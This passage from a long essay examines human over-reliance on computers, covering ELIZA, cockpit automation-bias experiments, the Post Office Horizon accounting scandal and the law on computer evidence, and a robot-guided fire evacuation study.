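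A simpler explanation is that the original effect was much smaller than it looked, or absent. With only ten people in each group, a large difference can arise by chance. Heyselaar's result does not distinguish this from a real change in people over 30 years. Some researchers had doubts long before 2022. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used a laboratory experiment to challenge the view that people treat computers and people in similar ways. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants made more effort to defer to or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. These results count only against the strong version of the theory, because people could be less polite to computers than to humans and still be somewhat polite to them.

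Researchers have since responded to Heyselaar in different ways. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts her result for desktop computers but expects the effect to hold for chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues. *One size fits all?* agrees with her, having found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* sets out a revised theory in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines.

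The novelty explanation is hard to test unless someone says in advance when a technology stops being new. Heyselaar lists robots among emerging technologies, while *One size fits all?* suggests they may no longer qualify. If novelty matters, ELIZA's first users were about as likely as anyone has been to treat a program socially, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how people treat familiar software such as an accounting package.

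### Why almost any reply would do

According to Weizenbaum, ELIZA could keep a conversation going with so little competence because he gave it the role of a psychiatrist. If a patient says she went for a long boat ride and her psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum had looked for a conversation in which one side need not know anything, and joked in 1984 that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender.

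DOCTOR rarely faced exceptional situations, because its role as a therapist made almost any input ordinary. The user could change the subject, contradict herself or type one word, and the reply would still be something a therapist might say. A program that sells train tickets, by contrast, faces an exceptional situation as soon as a customer asks something its rules do not cover.

ELIZA's fallback was also invisible. Passengers know when a lift has stopped, but a user who read "PLEASE GO ON" could not tell that the program had failed to find a keyword. Weizenbaum wrote that the aim so far had been to conceal ELIZA's lack of understanding, and that a useful successor would have to reveal it so that people could supply what was missing.

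He thought the illusion could break. People explain away a partner's odd replies for a while, but if the excuses become too elaborate, they may suddenly decide that the partner is not as clever as they thought. The therapist's role delayed that moment because people had to make fewer excuses for ELIZA's replies.

ELIZA is therefore weaker evidence against the factual reading of the robustness claim than it first appears. People were willing to talk to a program with almost no competence, but the task they used it for required hardly any. It does show that a designer can get people to accept a program by choosing an undemanding job for it instead of building a better one.

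An undemanding job also has exceptional situations. If a user had typed "I need an ambulance", ELIZA's first reply in the rotation would have been "WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT AN AMBULANCE". A human therapist would have stopped the therapy and called one. This hardly mattered at MIT in 1966, because nobody depended on ELIZA for help, but somebody might have in one of Sagan's booths.

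## Pilots and students who followed a faulty cockpit aid

ELIZA gave too little advice to show how readily people follow a computer's mistakes. Psychologists studied this in the 1990s with simulated cockpits. They gave people an automated aid, made it fail at planned moments, and counted how often people caught the failures.

They distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it. A writer makes an omission error if she overlooks "form" where she meant "from" because her spelling checker didn't underline it. She makes a commission error if she lets the checker change a correctly spelled surname that she could have checked on the letter in front of her.

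### Students with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Its abstract reports that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment and gives fuller figures, which are more favorable to the aid.

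Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their main job, which needed constant attention, was to use a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft lined up with a moving circle. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. These events happened 100 times over the eight trials.

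Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it recommended something that the map or gauges contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
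| Followed, of the 6 false recommendations | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct, of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student rejected all six false recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed every one. The 41 per cent is, if anything, a lenient count of omission errors, because Skitka treated any response, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed the event. (Her discussion puts these students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses in six leaves 59 per cent.)

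The students with the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong. The abstract's claim that people did better without an aid is therefore true only of the events the aid got wrong.

The students who supervised the aid did barely better than the aid would have done alone. It was right on 88 of the 100 events, and they scored 88.67. They corrected between five and six of its mistakes but went wrong on about five events where it was right.

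The students said afterwards that they thought the aid announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its recommendations were correct. The true figure was 94 per cent for both. By their own estimates, they under-trusted the aid, yet they followed about two in three of its false recommendations. If their answers are a fair measure of their trust, they over-relied on the aid without over-trusting it. The answers may not be a fair measure, because the students gave them at the end, and people tend to rate a machine lower after they have seen it fail.

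Answers to Skitka's other questions suggest a different explanation. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press account of the experiment, connects this with social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. People clap less loudly in a crowd than alone, and they may also make less effort when working with a computer, even if they don't have a high opinion of it.

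According to the correlation table in Skitka's report, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors themselves, although her text describes the opposite relationship. Suspicion may have made these students careful, but it is just as likely that careful students thought the aid failed more often because they caught more of its failures.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told some that they must verify the aid's recommendations, and taught others about omission and commission errors in advance. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. Pairs were no better than single students at noticing events the aid had not announced. Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

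### Airline pilots and a false fire alarm

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots rather than undergraduates earning course credit. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded the pilots before the flight that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the central warning display showed a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

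By their own standard, the pilots made a mistake when they shut down the engine. Ignoring a real fire is much worse than shutting down a healthy engine, but they had presumably considered this when they answered the questionnaire, and they still answered against shutting the engine down.

The pilots may not have known they were breaking their own rule. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who believes he saw a second sign of fire will think he did check.

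*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical article from 2026, distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak kind, people follow the machine without consulting evidence within easy reach. In the strong kind, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The pilots' false memories fit the weak kind better. They also fit a case between the two, in which somebody looks at a gauge but fails to take in what it shows. An instruction to check would help a pilot who had not looked, but it would do little for one who had looked and not taken in the reading.

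The false-alarm test had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the response was due to automation. Perhaps most pilots would shut down an engine on any single alarming sign. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment in which 25 per cent of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed its condition automatically.

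Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable they made the pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. This is a problem for Shneiderman's view that responsibility is the central issue, because making people answerable for a system, even if it is fair, may not make them watch it any better.

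### A steady aid and an erratic one

People have more reason to watch an aid that often fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that a changing failure rate also helps people catch failures. Their 40 participants ran a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the program missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant program were catching far fewer of its failures than those with the varying one.

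The researchers had predicted this. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) borrow the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device when she first encounters it, and that view hardens each time she encounters it again in the same way. She has reason to reconsider only when the device's performance varies.

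Their report describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a simulation that produced 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. A program caught 14 of these on its high setting and nine on its low setting, leaving the rest for the person to catch. In one group, the setting stayed constant, with half the people on high and half on low. In the other group, the program alternated between the two settings, so its average reliability was the same for both groups. After 40 minutes, the alternating group was catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions the program missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low.

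For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the program off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant group, who had worked with a steady program, improved but never reached the level of the others, so they were a worse backup when the program failed completely.

Designers have no obvious way to fix this. Nobody would make a good aid less reliable for half of every hour to keep its users alert, and the reliability of an aid that is nearly always right cannot vary much. Skitka told Aviation Today that "you cannot program for every possible contingency", which is a sound reason to keep a person in the cockpit. But her experiments and Parasuraman's suggest that the person may not be paying attention when something happens that the program doesn't cover.

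Surprisingly, in the constant group, people whose program missed seven malfunctions in every ten minutes caught no larger a share of those misses than people whose program missed two. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, since a large difference in the program's capability had little effect on how closely people watched. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

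### Is it a mistake to check rarely?

This behaviour is usually called complacency. NASA's manual for coding aviation incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that can reduce vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. A count of missed failures isn't enough to prove complacency under that definition, because it doesn't show that the assumption was unjustified.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they complain that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argue that a person who rarely checks a reliable aid may be dividing her attention correctly, because looking at a gauge that is almost certainly fine takes her eyes off the steering.

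A check is worth making only if

*q* × *h* > *k*

where *q* is the chance of a fault that the aid has not reported, *h* is the harm that the check would prevent, and *k* is what the check costs in attention. To use invented numbers, suppose that a check costs the equivalent of two seconds' work and that catching a fault saves 100 seconds. Checking then pays only when the chance of a fault is above 2 per cent. If the chance is one in 1,000, the best policy is never to check, and someone who follows it will miss every single fault. An experimenter who counted only missed faults would give her the worst possible score for doing the right thing.

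So the objection is logically correct, but it is less clear how far it excuses the people in these experiments. In its favour, participants in the 1992 experiment did roughly what they were told. Parasuraman and colleagues had instructed them to focus on steering and fuel because the program would handle the monitoring, although they were also to supervise the program. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the program was, and missed them only when they had other work to do.

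People with a steady program did no better at the other work, as they should have if they were saving their attention for it. The two groups in the 1992 experiment steered and managed fuel about equally well, so the extra vigilance of the people with the erratic program did not measurably hurt their other work. Skitka's students with the aid also steered no better than those without it, and they reported making just as much effort.

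*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection by calculating the best way to divide attention in a simulation of this kind. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the modellers applied it to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more "expensive" way. This is evidence against Moray and Inagaki's defence, but it depends on the penalties that the modellers assign to a look and to a missed fault, since anybody's inattention would be optimal if missing a fault carried a small enough penalty.

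Commission errors are harder to excuse in this way. A person waiting for an unannounced fault has to keep looking because she doesn't know when or where it will appear. When the aid recommends pressing the button for a particular gauge, she can check the recommendation with a single glance at that gauge. Skitka's students thought nearly one recommendation in five was wrong, so by the formula a glance is worthwhile if a wrong response does more than about five and a half times as much harm as the glance. A wrong response plainly does that much harm for a pilot with a real engine, but perhaps not for a student who gets her course credit either way, which is a real weakness of the experiments as evidence about cockpits.

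### When reliance stops paying

An aid can still be worth using even if its users make commission errors at the students' rate. In this example, the figures are again invented, apart from the 65 per cent. Suppose an aid is right in 95 per cent of cases, and its user accepts all of its correct advice and 65 per cent of its errors, and deals correctly with the rest. She would err in 3.25 per cent of cases with the aid, compared with 10 per cent working alone.

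In 1,000 cases, the aid makes 50 errors and she accepts 32.5 of them. With the aid, she therefore errs in 3.25 per cent of cases, about a third of her rate without it, even though she catches only about one in three of its mistakes.

That conclusion assumes that all errors do the same amount of harm. If each error she makes alone wastes one hour, 1,000 cases without the aid waste 100 hours. If each of the aid's errors that she fails to catch also wastes one hour, using the aid wastes only 32.5 hours. If each uncaught error wastes three hours, the total is 97.5, almost as much as without the aid. At ten hours each, the total is 325, and she would do far better without it. Using the aid wastes more time than working alone once each uncaught error wastes more than about 3.1 hours (100 ÷ 32.5).

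An uncaught error by the aid might well do more harm than one of her own, because she believes the aid has dealt with the matter and doesn't look at it again. The argument depends on this difference, because if her own errors were just as harmful, the aid would remain the better choice however harmful errors became.

She could also keep using the aid but check every case. Suppose that each uncaught error wastes ten hours, and that a two-minute check of each case would cut the share of the aid's errors she accepts from 65 to 5 per cent. The remaining errors would then waste 25 hours and the checks would take about 33. That total of 58 hours is much better than relying on the aid blindly, and better than working alone. So a person can be right to use an aid but wrong to leave it unchecked. Whether her reliance is misuse in Dzindolet and colleagues' sense depends on whether one judges the whole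 policy or the single decision.

The students' results leave a narrower margin than the invented ones. The aid gained the students 11.18 correct responses and lost them 6.19. If each error on a faulty event had done more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on any other event, the aid would have done more harm than good.

Skitka's experiment tested failures within the ordinary range. The aid failed on the same sorts of events that it usually handled well, so there was no reason to weight some events more heavily than others. Outside the laboratory, an aid is more likely to fail in situations that its makers did not foresee, and in a cockpit those can be the situations where a mistake matters most. An overall accuracy of 95 per cent would then overstate how far the aid can be relied on, and the students' rate of acceptance would be more worrying than the averages suggest.

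It is unclear whether people would accept errors at the same rate in strange situations, which might put them on their guard. The fire alarm came closest to testing this in these experiments, and the pilots' response to it gives little reason to expect more caution.

The experimenters also assigned the aid to the pilots and students, which means these studies tested reliance on a system that somebody else chose. The results cannot show whether people would have accepted such an aid if they had known its record.

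### Outside the cockpit

People in other jobs make similar errors with aids that need no intelligence. In a realistic 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that identified possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them detected a conflict than when they worked without it.

In medicine, decision-support programs can work by applying fixed rules to a patient's record, for example to warn that two drugs interact. Reviewers of the medical research have found the same mix of benefit and harm as in Skitka's table. The programs tend to improve clinicians' performance overall, but wrong advice sometimes leads clinicians to change a correct decision.

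Wrong advice seems to do more damage than silence. People who have been working with a correct diagnostic aid become slower and somewhat less accurate when they suddenly lose it, but their accuracy falls much further when it gives them a wrong diagnosis. Designers should therefore probably make an aid stay silent when it is unsure, if they can, even though silence leads to omission errors.

It is less settled how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. One estimate, from 2007, was that people would do better with no aid than with one less than about 70 per cent reliable. Other researchers have found that a less reliable aid can still help people who can see the raw information and combine it with the aid's output. Access to that information is therefore at least as important as the aid's accuracy. This fits the worked example, where an easy way of checking made a harmful aid useful again.

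Reviewers complain that researchers do not agree on what counts as automation bias and that workplaces do not report it systematically. Reviews up to 2025 have turned to newer AI tools, including language models, in health care, law and public administration, and still find the research on such workplaces limited. There is good evidence that people using simple aids accept some errors they could have caught, but no reliable figure for how often this happens at work. A hospital or office discovers an aid's error only if somebody checks, so its records will tend to omit the errors that people accepted.

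## The Post Office's Horizon accounts and the courts that believed them

Skitka's students could check their aid against gauges that were always right, but the managers of Britain's local post offices had no equally reliable way to check Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office installed in its branches from late 1999. If Horizon showed more money than the till held, a manager could see that the two disagreed but often could not tell which was wrong. The Post Office tended to blame the manager, and for about fifteen years criminal courts tended to agree.

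Horizon was very large but needed no intelligence. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), written by the judge who tried the main civil case, describes Horizon's calculations as essentially arithmetic. The system added up money and stock for thousands of branches and handled about 6 million transactions a day. It began as a project to pay welfare benefits by card, and the Post Office used it for branch accounts instead when that plan collapsed in 1999. Dr Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, called accounting one of the "most mature applications" of computers in business. That is a fair point and helps explain why a court would expect the figures to be right.

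Subpostmasters run their branches under contract. If a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office could require the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall. It also prosecuted subpostmasters privately for crimes such as theft and false accounting. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, it secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015 and prosecuted many more people. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, a Press Association report from October 2026, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

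The convictions took years to overturn. The High Court (2019) found that Horizon contained bugs, in a case brought by Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard appeals from 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013, and quashed 39 of their convictions. New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021) reports that the court criticised "egregious" failures of disclosure and investigation. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash most of the remaining convictions together. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports that a Commons committee later counted 611 convictions quashed under the Act.

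Far more people lost money than went to court. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports about £1,731 million in compensation to over 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) reports that the chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, could not rule out a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of how the Post Office had treated them.

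### How one transfer became four

Some places are too small for a full-time post office, so a subpostmaster from a larger branch may serve them for half a day a week from a van or a village hall. In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to one of these "outreach" branches. Fraser explains what went wrong:

1. Logging on to Horizon started a script, a short sequence of instructions. When Horizon forced a user to log out, a second script should have closed the first one properly, but it didn't.
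2. The first script therefore stayed on a list of unfinished processes.
3. The subpostmaster logged back in and recorded the transfer. The delivery screen then stayed open, with its "enter" button still working.
4. Each further press of "enter" made Horizon check the list. Because the list was not empty, Horizon treated the transfer as unfinished and repeated the last step, which was to record the money and print the receipts.

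When the screen seemed stuck, the subpostmaster naturally pressed "enter" three more times. Horizon recorded £32,000 although only £8,000 had moved, so the accounts differed from the cash by £24,000.

Accountants have used double-entry bookkeeping to catch mistakes since the fourteenth century. Each transaction produces two entries that cancel out. In Worden's example, a trader buys a sheep for five shillings. His money goes down by five shillings, the value of his sheep goes up by five, and the total stays the same. If he forgets one of the entries, the total changes, revealing the mistake. But if he records the whole purchase twice, both copies balance, and he will notice only when he counts his money or his sheep. A program that duplicates complete transactions can pass the check in the same way.

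Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, investigated and found 112 possible cases of the Dalmellington bug since February 2010, with 65 in the first year and between six and 16 in each later year. Fraser accepted that neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office had known it was a bug before late 2015. Fujitsu's record lists fixes in April 2010 and January 2011, which seems slightly inconsistent with that finding unless its engineers thought they were fixing something else.

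### Rare faults among six million transactions a day

If Horizon ran for 300 working days a year, it handled more than ten billion transactions over the period in which Fujitsu found those 112 cases. The Dalmellington bug therefore affected fewer than one transaction in 90 million, an error rate that few people could match at any task.

An average like this is a poor guide to the risk for a particular subpostmaster. Most branches could never encounter the Dalmellington bug because they had no outreach branch, but a subpostmaster who had one might encounter it quite easily just after a forced log-out. Other faults also came in clusters. The Callendar Square bug, which Fraser dates from 2000 to 2010, could duplicate cash that a subpostmaster moved between two positions in the same branch. Anne Chambers of Fujitsu wrote in 2006 that one branch had encountered the underlying problem two or three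 times within a few weeks, and that it had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

Rarity also made the Dalmellington bug harder to find. Worden said the Post Office corrected mistakes in cash transfers 20,000 times a year. The bug produced about 19 cases a year, so it would have accounted for roughly one correction in 1,000. The Post Office's barrister suggested to the subpostmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, that an outsider could not tell the bug from a person accidentally recording the same delivery twice. Fraser was puzzled that the Post Office thought this helped its case. If the two look the same, an investigator who finds what looks like a human error has not ruled out a computer error.

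It is tempting to argue that a system with so few errors was probably right about any given subpostmaster. The trouble is that the Post Office did not choose subpostmasters at random. It investigated those with shortfalls, so the relevant probability is the chance that a shortfall is false, given that there is one:

P(false | shortfall) = *f* / (*f* + *t*)

Here *f* is how often the computer creates a false shortfall and *t* is how often a real one occurs. As an invented example, suppose that 12,000 branches each produce 12 accounts a year, that computer faults create a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000, and that theft creates a real one in one account in 5,000. Each year there would be about 14 false shortfalls and 29 real ones. About a third of the subpostmasters with large shortfalls would be innocent, even though the computer creates no false shortfall in 99.99 per cent of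 accounts.

The share of suspects who are innocent rises if subpostmasters become more honest. If theft falls by half while the software stays the same, half of those with large shortfalls are innocent. Over 15 years, the same very low fault rate would put more than 200 innocent people under suspicion. Real shortfalls can also come from honest mistakes, which would make the share of thieves even smaller.

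### Does an error count if somebody corrects it?

The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust. At the trial it argued that safeguards found and corrected the effects of bugs, without claiming that Horizon had none, so "robust" described the safeguards as well as the program.

Worden's argument depended on distinguishing lasting effects from "transient" ones. He counted a bug's effect on a branch's accounts as transient if the Post Office later sent a transaction correction, an adjustment to those accounts. The argument works quite well for the Dalmellington bug. The Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected 108 of the 112 cases at the time, and Fraser found no evidence that any subpostmaster had lost money because of the bug.

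Fraser still rejected it. He pointed out that transaction corrections came from outside Horizon, so they could not show that Horizon itself was sound. Worden had said that it was "straightforward" for Horizon to detect a mismatch between the cash sent and the cash received, but Horizon had failed to detect the Dalmellington mismatches, which were still errors even though somebody corrected them. Fraser went further and held that the bug had a "lasting impact" on branch accounts, which seems a strange description of losses that the Post Office had reversed.

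Worden's method was a reasonable way to measure the harm a bug had done, but a poor way to decide whether to believe Horizon in a dispute. A correction depended on somebody accepting that the figure was wrong, and the Post Office refused to accept that when it prosecuted. So a court could not infer that Horizon's figure was right just because nobody had corrected it.

Correcting accounts one at a time can also leave the cause in place. Because of the Suspense Account bug, Horizon failed to delete some temporary figures from late 2010 and reused them a year later. The two branches with the largest discrepancies complained, and the Post Office wrote off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate. The same figures came back the following year. A branch's complaint reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and Fujitsu found the cause within three days. The bug affected 14 branches, one of which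 showed a loss of £9,799.88.

The Post Office also argued that another bug needed "an unusual sequence of events". When a subpostmaster with a discrepancy tried to close the accounting period, Horizon displayed a choice between moving the discrepancy into a separate account and cancelling. If the subpostmaster cancelled and then closed the period in the same session, the discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the central records. The bug affected about 60 branches. Fraser did not think the sequence was particularly unusual, since somebody with an unexplained discrepancy might well press "cancel". A rare situation can still be within a system's ordinary range, and this one seems to have been, because the designers had put the cancel button on the screen.

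Under cross-examination, Coyne agreed that the version of Horizon in use by then was "relatively robust". He also accepted that one could assume safeguards worked in typical cases where everything operated as designed. But when there was a bug, he wanted evidence of what had actually happened, while the Post Office's barrister preferred to ask whether the safeguards would have caught the error. This was probably their most important disagreement, because a safeguard may also fail in the conditions that cause the fault.

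The experts eventually agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser (2019), in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, listed 29 headings but found that several had no effect on branch accounts. Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* summarises the findings, later accepted by the Court of Appeal, that Horizon was not robust, that its reliability was questionable, and that it was not good enough to justify the Post Office's confidence in it.

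### The presumption that a computer works

English law had once required more from anyone who relied on a computer. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and "that at all material times the computer was operating properly".

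In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69, and Parliament did so without replacing it. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, a rule that SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces to the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Solicitors Journal notes that the Post Office had argued for the change, which took effect in 2000, the year it began to prosecute people based on Horizon's figures.

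There is a good practical case for some presumption of this kind. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) observes that computer evidence is used in cases ranging from complex fraud to driving offences, which courts handle in very large numbers. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, any defendant could demand that an engineer check it, and the engineer would usually find nothing wrong. The presumption is also rebuttable (Mason, 2025, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*), so a defendant who has evidence of a fault can present it.

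Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters either. In 2012 a Post Office witness could have honestly sworn that Horizon was operating properly, because nobody had yet recognised the Dalmellington bug. A court could have accepted this and convicted. The old test was whether the computer was operating properly, and a computer that handles millions of transactions correctly can easily pass it while getting one branch's account wrong.

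The main objection to the presumption is that defendants may have no way to rebut it. Requiring them to produce evidence of a fault is reasonable only if they can get that evidence. Worden put Horizon's documentation alone at more than 100,000 documents, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the public inquiry has shown that the Post Office knew about bugs that subpostmasters could not see and did not tell the people it prosecuted.

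Paul Marshall, a barrister, calls the Law Commission's recommendation a "colossal" error. He thinks it rested on the false beliefs that most computer errors are apparent to the operator and that operators cause most of them. Each belief can make the other harder to correct. If a bug leaves no visible sign, people will blame the operator for its effects, and their records will then seem to confirm that operators cause most errors. For years, anyone who looked at a Dalmellington case would have had reason to count it as an operator error.

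A compromise might keep the presumption for simple devices with a good test record, but require anyone who relies on a large system to disclose its fault records first. That would be much easier than proving the whole system sound. Fujitsu kept fault records for Horizon, though they would not have revealed a bug that Fujitsu itself had failed to recognise. Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* draws the more general lesson that one should never assume computer records are always accurate. That seems right, but a court still has to decide which records to question.

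The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Probable Futures, a group of academics, replied that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated, because some newer software gives probabilities and its output can be uncertain even when nothing has broken. In September 2026 the ministry's page still described the exercise as a "closed call for evidence", which suggests that it had not published a decision. Solicitors Journal reports that the court service in England and Wales covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to disappear.

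### Who trusted Horizon?

The people who used Horizon every day were often the ones who doubted it, which makes it a less clear example of over-trust in a program with no intelligence than it first appears. A Post Office court document quotes Fraser's finding that the Post Office ended Bates's contract while he was "expressly challenging the accuracy of Horizon". Other subpostmasters telephoned to report discrepancies, including one of £109 that turned out to come from the bug involving the "cancel" button.

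It is unclear how many subpostmasters distrusted Horizon. Those who complained or sued were presumably among the most suspicious, and others may have believed the system and blamed themselves or their staff. A guilty plea does not show that a defendant believed Horizon, since she may have pleaded guilty because she expected the court to believe it. A subpostmaster could also trust Horizon to add up the price of some stamps but distrust its figure for the month, which would be sensible because it limits trust to what the system did well.

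The Post Office chose Horizon for its subpostmasters, so they had to rely on it whether or not they trusted it. They also had to pay for its errors.

Whether the Post Office over-trusted Horizon depends on what its managers believed, and different managers may have believed different things at different times. If they sincerely believed that the figures were right, they over-trusted it. If they knew that the figures might be wrong and prosecuted anyway, they relied on Horizon without trusting it, and "over-trust" understates what they did wrong. The inquiry may eventually settle this, but Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that the five remaining volumes of his report were still some months from completion. Howl, in *Without professional standards in tech, an AI Post Office scandal is inevitable*, quotes the first volume on "misplaced reliance upon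 data produced by Horizon". "Reliance" is the safer word for now because it fits both cases.

The courts come closest to over-trust in the ordinary sense, but they are an unusual case. Unlike the pilots in the automation-bias experiments, they often lacked the evidence against the machine, because the Post Office had not disclosed it. The law also required judges to presume that Horizon worked unless someone produced evidence against it, even if they privately doubted computers. A legal system can therefore rely too much on a computer even if none of its judges has an unreasonable opinion of computers.

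So the claim that people over-trust simple computer systems has to specify which people. Better user training or an on-screen warning would have done little for subpostmasters who already suspected the software and could not get anyone to listen. It would have been more useful for the Post Office and the courts to treat users' complaints as evidence about the system.

The same division affects Maes's argument that errors are acceptable when they do little harm. Weighing a program's benefits against the harm from its mistakes makes sense when one person receives both. With Horizon, the Post Office had the benefit of automated accounts, while subpostmasters bore much of the harm from false shortfalls. An institution that considers only the harm to itself can find a fragile system acceptable.

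Horizon is not an agent, so its long use does not directly refute the factual reading of the robustness claim. It does suggest that the claim is weakest where one party chooses the system and another bears the consequences. Bates and others objected to Horizon's failures, but the Post Office kept using it.

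## What people do after they have seen a machine fail

Subpostmasters who had seen Horizon go wrong had to keep using it. The factual reading of the robustness claim depends partly on the assumption that people with a choice will stop using a machine that has just failed. Experiments on this have produced opposite results. In one, people followed a robot out of a smoky building minutes after watching it lose its way. In another, people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, although their own forecasts were worse.

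### A robot guide in a smoky hallway

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building during a fire alarm. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know what the experiment was about. Each followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and with half the volunteers it made mistakes on the way, such as entering the wrong room and circling it twice.

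While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had originally come through.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it go astray. Robinette had expected those 13 to ignore it. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people took part, but the experimenters excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the room. If so, the 26 were only the people who came out and met the robot.

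Another 16 people took part in follow-up tests with worse failures. For some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit, and most still did not leave by the way they had come in. Robinette gave the combined figures for all 42 participants in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016): 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All five who did not follow it were therefore in the follow-up tests, along with 11 who did.

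Thirteen people are too few to reveal a small effect. If the robot's mistakes stopped one person in ten from following it, there would still be a 25 per cent chance that all 13 followed. If they stopped half, the chance would be one in 8,192. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mistakes had no large effect under these conditions.

### Following without trusting

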